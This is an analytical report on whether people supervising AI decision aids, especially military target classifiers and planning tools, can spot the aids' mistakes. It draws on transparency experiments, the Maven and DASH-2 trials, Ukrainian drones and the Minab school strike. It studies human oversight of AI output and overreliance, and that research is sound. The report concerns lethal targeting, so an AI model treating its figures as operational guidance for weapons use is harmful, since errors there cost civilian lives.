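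For the "missile" track, the first level might show that the software is looking for threats to the ship and recommends engaging this track first. The second would list the track's speed, its descent and the unanswered IFF query. The third would show the predicted time of impact. Only the second level would help an operator much in catching a wrong label. The predicted impact time is based on the object being a missile, so it could make a mislabelled jet seem even more urgent.

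### Choosing a vehicle in 25 seconds

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 simulated missions. The better choice depended on how soon each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it would use. Each mission gave these factors different weights, such as 80%, 10% and 10%. A map showed four conditions, such as rain, and one to three of them lay on a vehicle's path and changed its scores.

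A decision aid called the Recommender proposed one of two vehicles. Participants had up to 25 seconds to accept the proposal or choose the other, and then found out whether they and the Recommender had been right. The Recommender was right 75% of the time, and the researchers warned participants it was only "reasonably reliable".

In one block of 100 missions, participants saw a basic display that showed how heavily the Recommender weighted each factor. In the other block, they saw a full display that also showed which vehicle it rated better on each factor. Bar graphs showed the scores it had calculated, the conditions it had allowed for, and how much it had added or subtracted for each condition.

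Suppose arrival time has a weight of 80%. Vehicle 1 would take 12 minutes and vehicle 2 would take 14, but rain on vehicle 1's path adds 5 minutes, so vehicle 2 is the better choice. If the Recommender does not account for the rain, it proposes vehicle 1. The full display then shows a score of 12 for vehicle 1 with no rain symbol above it, although the map shows rain on its path. A participant who compares the score and missing symbol with the map knows that the advice is wrong and why.

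All the Recommender's wrong advice came from errors like this one, in which it either missed a condition or adjusted a score by the wrong amount. The full display showed these errors. In 10% of the cases where its advice was right, the Recommender made similar errors that didn't change the answer, so participants couldn't assume the advice was wrong whenever they saw an error.

### More good advice accepted, but no more errors caught

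The table shows the averages that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft reported for the two displays.

| Measure | Basic display | Full display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hits | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

With the full display, people were faster, found the work slightly easier and made about four more correct decisions in every 100 missions. Nearly all of the extra correct decisions came from accepting good advice. They missed about seven of every 25 wrong recommendations with either display.

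On the cruiser, a higher hit rate protects the ship because its crew engages more of the real missiles, while a correct rejection protects the crew of the friendly jet. Correct rejections matter more for judging whether people can diagnose failures, because an operator who accepts everything without looking will score 100% on hits.

The full display made people better at telling good advice from bad, but also more willing to agree with the Recommender. On wrong advice the two effects roughly cancelled out, which is why correct rejections didn't rise even though sensitivity did. Based on the average rates, the gain in sensitivity alone would have raised correct rejections from 72% to about 77%.

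With the full display, participants made 87 right decisions out of 100. They could have made about 92 by refusing the advice whenever the Recommender's working contained an error. They would then have refused all 25 wrong recommendations in a block and only seven or eight good ones. Participants must often have overlooked errors on the screen, or seen them and misjudged whether they mattered.

Participants chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time in practice missions without the Recommender. They did no better with its advice and the basic display, even though they had more experience by then.

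The Recommender's advice came from a short calculation, and the researchers had planted its mistakes, so the displays could show each one as a missing symbol or a wrong number. A neural network's display may not be able to do this, because a network that mistakes a jet for a missile hasn't skipped a step that could be shown as missing. Designers could print the track's speed and IFF status beside the label, but if the network had used only the picture, that list would not be its reasoning. Transparency therefore had an unusually good chance of helping people catch errors in this experiment, but it did not help them catch more.

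### When the deadline falls to 12 seconds

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, used a similar vehicle task and gave people either 25 or 12 seconds. With less time, people used the advice less accurately and found the work harder. The fuller display improved accuracy but did not offset the harm done by the shorter deadline.

Suppose, for illustration, that the fuller display raised accuracy from 80% to 84% when people had 25 seconds, and from 70% to 74% when they had 12. The display would help equally at both time limits, but people with 12 seconds would still be 10 percentage points less accurate. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process the extra information.

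Twelve seconds is a demanding limit for this task. In the experiment with 131 students, who had up to 25 seconds per decision, correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average, so a 12-second limit would have cut many of them short. The display still helped under the shorter limit, which is encouraging, but Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that the benefit again came more from hits than from correct rejections. An operator facing a missile may also have less than 12 seconds, and these results can't show at what point people no longer have time to use a display.

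### Why seeing the reasoning didn't lead to more checking

If people accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort, a display that makes checking easier should help. It did in the maze experiments, where people could see when a recommended route ran through a wall. The Recommender's errors were harder to spot. Participants could find a missing rain symbol only by comparing the graph with the map.

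People may also treat an aid's reasoning as a substitute for checking its advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) gave participants a calculator they could use to verify the aid's advice for a small financial penalty. When the display revealed more of the aid's reasoning, people used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. When more money was at stake, they checked more often and rejected more wrong advice, so they were evidently able to catch more errors when they had a reason to try.

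In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested whether people would use the reasoning more carefully if they had asked for it. In two experiments with 73 and 88 students, participants could request the full display whenever they wanted. It appeared at once and without penalty, yet they requested it on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, where 21 students never requested it. Participants in the first experiment requested it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not for missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Letting people choose did not make their decisions more accurate.

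In the first experiment, people who saw the full display without having to request it accepted 92% of the good advice, up from 88%, but only because they had become more willing to agree. Their sensitivity didn't improve. In the second experiment, the full display improved sensitivity only among people who saw it in the last of three blocks, which suggests that they needed practice with the task to benefit.

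Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six experiments on the vehicle task. Across all six, the full display raised hits, sensitivity and agreement with the aid, but not correct rejections, so the result for the 131 students is unlikely to be a fluke. But the experiments all came from the same research group and used nearly the same task, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of aid. In an earlier vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, transparency lowered both correct rejections and sensitivity.

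Some people benefit more from these displays than others. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that transparency improved decisions only for participants with higher attentional control, roughly the ability to focus on relevant information and ignore distractions. A navy could select operators for this ability, though it would still need to check that they caught more errors and didn't just accept more good advice.

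An experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, described by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, had a more worrying result for weapons. Participants learned before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. Transparency helped them reject more wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable, perhaps because they then didn't look at the reasoning closely. A navy would want to field only a classifier that is nearly always right, so its operators would have little reason to study the display closely enough to catch the classifier's rare errors.

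### When a confidence label helps

In the experiment with 131 students, 67 also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each proposal. The researchers told them that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. The labels were accurate, since in each block of 100 missions, 45 of the 50 "highly confident" proposals and 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones were right. Neural networks' confidence scores are often much less well calibrated.

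People who saw the confidence labels did no better overall than people who didn't, but they did respond to the labels. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they took longer, caught 74% of the errors and accepted 87% of the good advice. When it was highly confident, they caught 64% of the errors and accepted 91% of the good advice. The label changed how willing they were to agree, but their sensitivity, meaning how well they could tell right advice from wrong, was about the same in both cases.

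Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found no sign that the full display helped most on low-confidence missions. They had expected that it might, because low confidence could prompt people to study the reasoning more closely.

The lower catch rate for "highly confident" advice is a serious problem when a classifier is confidently wrong. If the network gives an approaching jet a score of 99% for "missile", its accurate record on other tracks will make the operator less likely to question that score.

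Confidence information helped pilots in a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter. A decision aid advised the pilots on how to deal with ice forming on their aircraft. Some saw a graph of the aid's current confidence, while others knew only how reliable it was overall. Those who saw the graph were less likely to follow wrong advice.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that the results may differ because low confidence meant something different in each study. The icing aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. A pilot could therefore do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so. If high and low confidence appeared equally often, this rule would give the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 57% for accepting all advice. The students' aid was right 60% of the time even when it was only somewhat confident,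 so the same rule would have lowered their accuracy from 75% to 65%.

The pilots could also apply their rule without diagnosing what had gone wrong with the aid. They only needed to know that its low-confidence advice was usually wrong, and they sometimes rejected good advice as a result. The same rule could work for an image classifier if most of its low-confidence labels were wrong. But when only one label in a hundred is wrong overall, even a good monitor will flag more correct labels than wrong ones. A low score on the "missile" track would then be a reason to look again, but not to hold fire.

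Other experiments on confidence information have also had mixed results. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether a picture contained more blue or more orange dots. An aid displayed its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage, and none of these formats improved how people used its advice. Wiczorek and Manzey found that alarms with several levels of urgency worked better than simple on-off alarms. Their participants also had a second task, which may have made a quick indication of where to look more useful. An operator watching many tracks is in a similar position, so the students' result doesn't rule out that confidence labels could help on a ship.

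### Showing the advice before or after the operator has judged

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) studied when people should see an AI's advice. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by following rules that differed for each alien. One group saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation before deciding. A second group gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice and could then change it. A third group had no AI, and a fourth got a random mixture of the three conditions.

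In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, and those under time pressure also had a timer for each puzzle. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster than those in the other conditions but accepted more wrong advice. Without time pressure, the researchers found no such difference. They think the advice acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust, and that people in a hurry stop adjusting too soon.

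This suggests that a crew should identify the track before seeing the software's label. But if the crew has only radar data, its first guess may depend on the same speed and missing IFF reply that misled the software. Identifying the track first also takes time, and a delay of a few seconds is much more dangerous when a real missile is approaching than in an experiment with puzzles about an alien.

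An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timer on and off between five-minute blocks. Adding time pressure changed how people behaved, but removing it did little to reverse the change. In both experiments, Swaroop and colleagues could use people's behavior in the first half to predict who would rely too much on the AI in the second. In an exploratory analysis of the larger experiment, only the people who didn't rely too much on the AI were more accurate with its help than both the AI alone and people working without it. A navy might therefore learn more by testing how individual operators respond to wrong advice than by looking only at a display's average effect.

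### Convoys, cockpits and control rooms

In some military simulations, an AI agent's reasons did help people catch its errors. In the US Army Research Laboratory study *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of them wrong. In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave its reasons. People became more complacent again when the researchers added information that made the situation ambiguous.

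In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons made little difference. Reasons may therefore help most when people have no other way to judge the advice, which could be true of an operator with a radar track and no camera. But Wright and colleagues also conclude that people's knowledge of their surroundings profoundly affects how well they use an agent. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 would probably have gained more from a view of the wider airspace than from a fuller explanation of the software's label.

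Recent work with serving aviators is less favourable to transparency. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flying hours. They had to respond to warning lights within five seconds, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and balance fuel between tanks, all at once. When software predicted that an aviator had too much or too little to do, it either offered to take over one of these tasks or took it over without asking.

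A display of what this software was doing and why increased the aviators' workload and reduced their understanding of the situation. The students with the vehicle task, however, had found the work easier with a fuller display. One likely reason is that the students had only one task, while the aviators had to interrupt other tasks to look at the display. An operator who is also following a radio and a dozen other tracks is in a position more like the aviators'.

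Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding this information by default and letting aviators decide when to hand over a task. That may suit software that assigns cockpit tasks, but they measured workload, awareness and trust, not whether aviators caught wrong identifications. Their recommendation shouldn't be applied to weapons without testing whether operators catch such errors. Army researchers are already working on displays for soldiers who must decide whether someone is a threat. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, used virtual reality to simulate headsets that would show an AI system's uncertain threat assessments.

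The most realistic simulations involved licensed nuclear crews. For *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) ran three studies in a full-scale control room simulator. In the first two, the displays showed what automatic controllers and safety devices were doing to individual plant components, and the crews performed better. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit disappeared.

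A light showing the true position of the relief valve at Three Mile Island would have provided the first kind of transparency. Software that recommends or carries out an engagement is closer to the automation in the third study. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore urge designers not to assume that what works for components will also work for software that acts more like an agent.

### What students in simulations can show

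The table compares the main experiments by their effect on caught errors. "Not studied" means that the experiment was not about deadlines.

| Experiment | Participants | Deadline | Aid and display | Effect on caught errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | 131 students | 25 s | Vehicle advice with reasoning and confidence labels | No overall change from either |
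| Tatasciore and Loft | Volunteers | 25 s or 12 s | Vehicle advice with reasoning | Accuracy rose, mainly through hits |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 73 and 88 students | 24 s and 30 s | Vehicle advice with reasoning, fixed or on request | No change |
| Swaroop and colleagues | 159 and 316 volunteers | Timer on each puzzle | Medical puzzles with advice and explanation | In the larger experiment, fewer caught under pressure when advice came first |
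| McGuirl and Sarter | Pilots | Not studied | Icing advice with a confidence graph | More caught |
| Wright and colleagues | Volunteers | Not studied | Route advice with reasons | More caught when people had little other information |
| Vogl and colleagues | 24 Army aviators | 5 s for warning lights | Software that took over cockpit jobs | Not measured |
| Skraaning and Jamieson | Licensed nuclear crews | Not studied | Displays of plant automation | Performance improved in two of three studies |

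Students are useful participants because researchers can recruit enough of them to distinguish a small effect from chance and can give them all the same 200 missions. The vehicle experiments are good evidence that people don't automatically catch more errors when a display reveals them, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many errors a trained crew would catch.

A crew with more practice could do better than the students, who had only a couple of hours to learn the task and benefited more from the full display as they gained experience. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that studies of experts in more realistic simulations have generally found that transparency improves performance, but they advise care when decisions are urgent.

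Other differences would probably make a crew perform worse than the students. The students received wrong advice on one mission in four or five and learned after each mission whether the aid had been right. An operator may go years without seeing a wrong label and may never find out about one that did no harm. The students also had nothing else to watch, and they risked losing only part of a bonus of 30 Australian dollars. These experiments can't show whether a crew's extra training would make up for these disadvantages.

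## Reports from military trials and combat

Armed forces rarely publish how often their neural networks are wrong or how often operators notice the errors, so most of what outsiders know comes from officers' remarks and journalists' unnamed sources.

### A target recogniser that was usually wrong

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well when its sensor searched for one surface-to-surface missile and viewed the scene at a slant. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On that data the program was right "maybe about 25 percent" of the time, Simpson said, while its confidence was 90%.

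Simpson blamed the training data. Networks often stay confident when conditions change. This is harder to fix in military work because pictures of foreign missiles from many angles are scarce. Developers increasingly use artificial images to make up the shortfall.

An operator who believed the program's 90% confidence would expect about one wrong label in ten, but seven or eight would be wrong. The operator could not tell this from one label, but probably could by checking a few against the actual objects. If the errors were independent, at least three of any four labels would be wrong about 74% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for a program that was right 90% of the time. An operator who can confirm what some of the objects are can therefore detect this kind of failure quickly.

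Diagnosis would be harder because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. Even the Air Force could not tell from this comparison alone which change caused the failure.

Very little else about the test is public. Simpson didn't say how many images the test used, and it is unclear whether 25% was the share of missiles the program found or the share of its detections that were correct. There is also no sign that an operator was using the program. The figures are one general's rounded summary. They are decent evidence that a military classifier can be badly overconfident, since laboratory tests have found the same thing, but they don't establish how often this happens or whether an operator would notice.

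### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for a system in service are for Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage for possible targets. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Air Force Times attributes these numbers to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

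The figures have resurfaced in coverage of the 2026 war with Iran, where readers can easily mistake them for results from that war. But Bloomberg had published its report by February 2024, when OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarised it. Maven has changed a lot since then. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that it gained a large language model from Anthropic in late 2024 and that commanders can now use it to generate and rank lists of targets. The old figures measure how well Maven recognised objects, not the quality of those lists.

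They also compare software working alone with analysts working alone. If both looked at the same 100 objects, and the software got 40 wrong and the analysts 16, then the analysts must have correctly labeled at least 24 objects that the software got wrong. An analyst who always accepted Maven's label would get all of those wrong. There seems to be no public figure for how many wrong labels analysts reject after seeing Maven's answer, which is the figure needed to judge how well they catch failures.

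According to OODA Loop's summary, during an exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in the summer of 2020, the software identified a decommissioned tank in satellite images and asked soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps to check the label. They confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. A parked tank is about as easy a target to check as an operator could get. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but doesn't explain what went wrong.

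Information about where Maven's models fail is more useful to an operator. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30% success rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. The models also performed poorly with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

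A soldier who knows that the classifier does badly in snow can roughly diagnose its failures without a saliency map, because anyone can see whether a picture contains snow. When accuracy is 30%, the soldier would be right more often by doubting every label than by accepting every one. This only works for conditions that somebody has tested, and only if users are warned about them. It is unclear whether Maven's users get such warnings.

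Users also need time to check a network's output. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used 20 people for targeting work that had required 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check them was eroding. If 20 people divided 5,000 targets a day among themselves and worked around the clock, they would have just under six minutes for each target. That is longer than the ten seconds available for a "missile" track, but it isn't long for comparing old pictures or telephoning a colleague.

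### What drone pilots in Ukraine can see

Some attack drones in Ukraine use software to steer the last part of the flight. The pilot marks an object in the video, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. If the software starts tracking a nearby car instead of the marked truck while the link is working, the pilot may see the marker move and take back control. If the link has gone, the pilot can't detect the mistake, and no explanation on the screen would help.

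First-hand accounts from pilots who have watched software pick the wrong object are hard to find. The closest is an Air Force Times interview with Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds and deploys semi-autonomous drones. He said automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged.

That figure covers targets the software misses, not wrong objects it locks on to. A pilot who can see a vehicle that the software has not picked out knows at once that the software has failed, and can fly the drone by hand. A wrong lock is harder to notice because it looks much like a correct one. Matviyuk runs a company that makes these drones and gave no number of flights, so the figure is only a rough impression from someone with relevant experience.

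He said that an operator always gives the final command to strike, and the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to the newspaper said the same. This describes the manufacturers' policy but doesn't show what pilots notice before giving the command. Frequent failures may at least keep pilots alert. Matviyuk wants to use "the human element less and less", and if better software makes failures rare, pilots may watch less closely.

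### Air Force plans with subtle mistakes

In the summer of 2025 the US Air Force held a two-week trial in Nevada called DASH-2. Seven teams of developers watched crews match aircraft and weapons to targets, then built AI tools to help them. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the crews took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the AI produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times as fast per plan. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked.

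Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the work, told reporters that these plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense paraphrases him as saying that the mistakes were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example, a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor against a target under cloud.

A planner who knows the weapon and the weather can diagnose that mistake, since the software evidently left out the cloud. The mistake resembles the missing rain symbol in the vehicle experiments. A display listing the conditions the software considered might expose it, although such a display didn't help the students catch more errors. Planners know far more than the students did, but their plans can also go wrong in more ways.

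Checking would also take away much of the AI's speed advantage. If a planner needed one minute to check each plan, ten plans would take about ten minutes, and the AI would be about five times faster instead of 400. That would still be valuable, but a commander who has been promised plans in eight seconds might not allow ten minutes for checking.

Claude's admission is fairly credible because it reflects badly on his own program, and the Air Force had just praised the same trial in a press release as proof that people and machines could work together. However, he didn't give an error rate or say how many bad plans the crews caught. He blamed the mistakes on the short development time. It is also unclear whether the tools used neural networks, since his statement that developers had to make sure "all the right factors are included" would apply equally to hand-written software.

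The War Zone also mentions an earlier DARPA test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. This is a rare public example of someone refusing a military AI system's help during use, but it is unclear whether he was right.

### A school listed as a naval facility

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US targeting records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

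There is no public evidence that a neural network misread an image of the school. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the strike to faulty historical data and calls it a human error. But it also says AI tools were almost certainly involved in other parts of the targeting work. Klare cites US officials who told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

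Satellite images show that a wall separated the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry, even though the school had its own website.

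Old imagery can't be the whole explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall and the playground were already there by then, so if that date is right, someone who looked closely at the old picture could still have questioned the label.

A confidence score or saliency map would not have exposed the mistake, because the error was in the database's record of the building's use. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, that record did not show the current state of what it described. A classifier shown the site might have correctly answered "building, 97%", with a bright patch on the roof. A transparency display could even have made the target look more convincing by giving "Revolutionary Guard facility" as the reason for the recommendation. It would have been more useful to show when someone last checked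 the entry and to warn that another database contradicted it.

Accounts published in September 2026 describe a larger role for AI than early reports did. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

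Both accounts could be true. The software may have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check it did not perform, much as the Gettysburg's crew relied on an IFF system that wasn't working. This overreliance differs from the kind seen in the experiments, where people understood what the aid did and chose whether to accept its advice. Some staff at Minab seem to have misunderstood what the software was checking.

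After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag contradictions. An unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg (in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times) that they had already caught some anomalies. A tool like this addresses the fault better than a heat map would, but nobody has published how many bad entries it misses or how many good ones it wrongly flags. If it wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, staff would have 50 extra cases to investigate.

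US forces might not have had time to check each target thoroughly in February. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Investigators said Maven had reduced hours of work on target lists to several minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians by about 90%, leaving one person at Central Command, and no one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. An operator who sees a track labeled "missile" has only seconds because a missile may be approaching, but US forces chose when to strike Minab and could have spent another day checking the building.

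Outsiders can check the satellite images, which are public, but the claims about Maven come from unnamed officials who may have reasons to blame the software, the staffing cuts or one another. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* repeat many of the same claims, but both credit the same Bloomberg investigation, so their agreement with the Los Angeles Times does not independently confirm those claims.

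The Pentagon's own report could settle some of these questions. The Straits Times reported that it was nearly complete by October 2026, but that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. That conclusion concerns the legal duty to check a target, whether or not AI contributed to the mistake.

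### What the Pentagon requires of operator displays

The US policy closest to a rule on diagnosability is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists quoted its aim of reducing failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The directive lists causes of failure including human error, coding errors and failures in human-machine interaction.

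The 2012 directive required displays and controls that trained operators could readily understand, that gave feedback on the system's status, and that provided clear procedures for switching functions on and off. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in a database of AI policies, adds that people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

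Clear feedback on the launchers' mode might have kept a Patriot battery from shooting down an F/A-18 in 2003, but the directive's requirements help less when a classifier mislabels an object. A trained operator can readily understand "missile, 91%" without being able to tell that the object is a jet, and status feedback may correctly show that every component is working. The directive helps operators respond safely, and perhaps detect a broken part, more than it helps them diagnose a classifier's mistake.

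The directive may not cover Maven, because Maven recommends targets to people who order strikes with other weapons. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions need updating and that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

The requirements may also have changed. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had 90 days to complete it. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding or compressed testing. Gallego (2026) was also concerned that the revision might curtail commanders' and operators' ability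 to exercise judgement over the use of force. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

There appears to be no public evidence that operators of a fielded weapon with learned perception can recognise its mistakes in time, or even that such a weapon's display meets the directive's more general standard. The Pentagon could provide such evidence by testing trained crews under realistic deadlines and publishing their hits and correct rejections. It may already have run such tests in secret.
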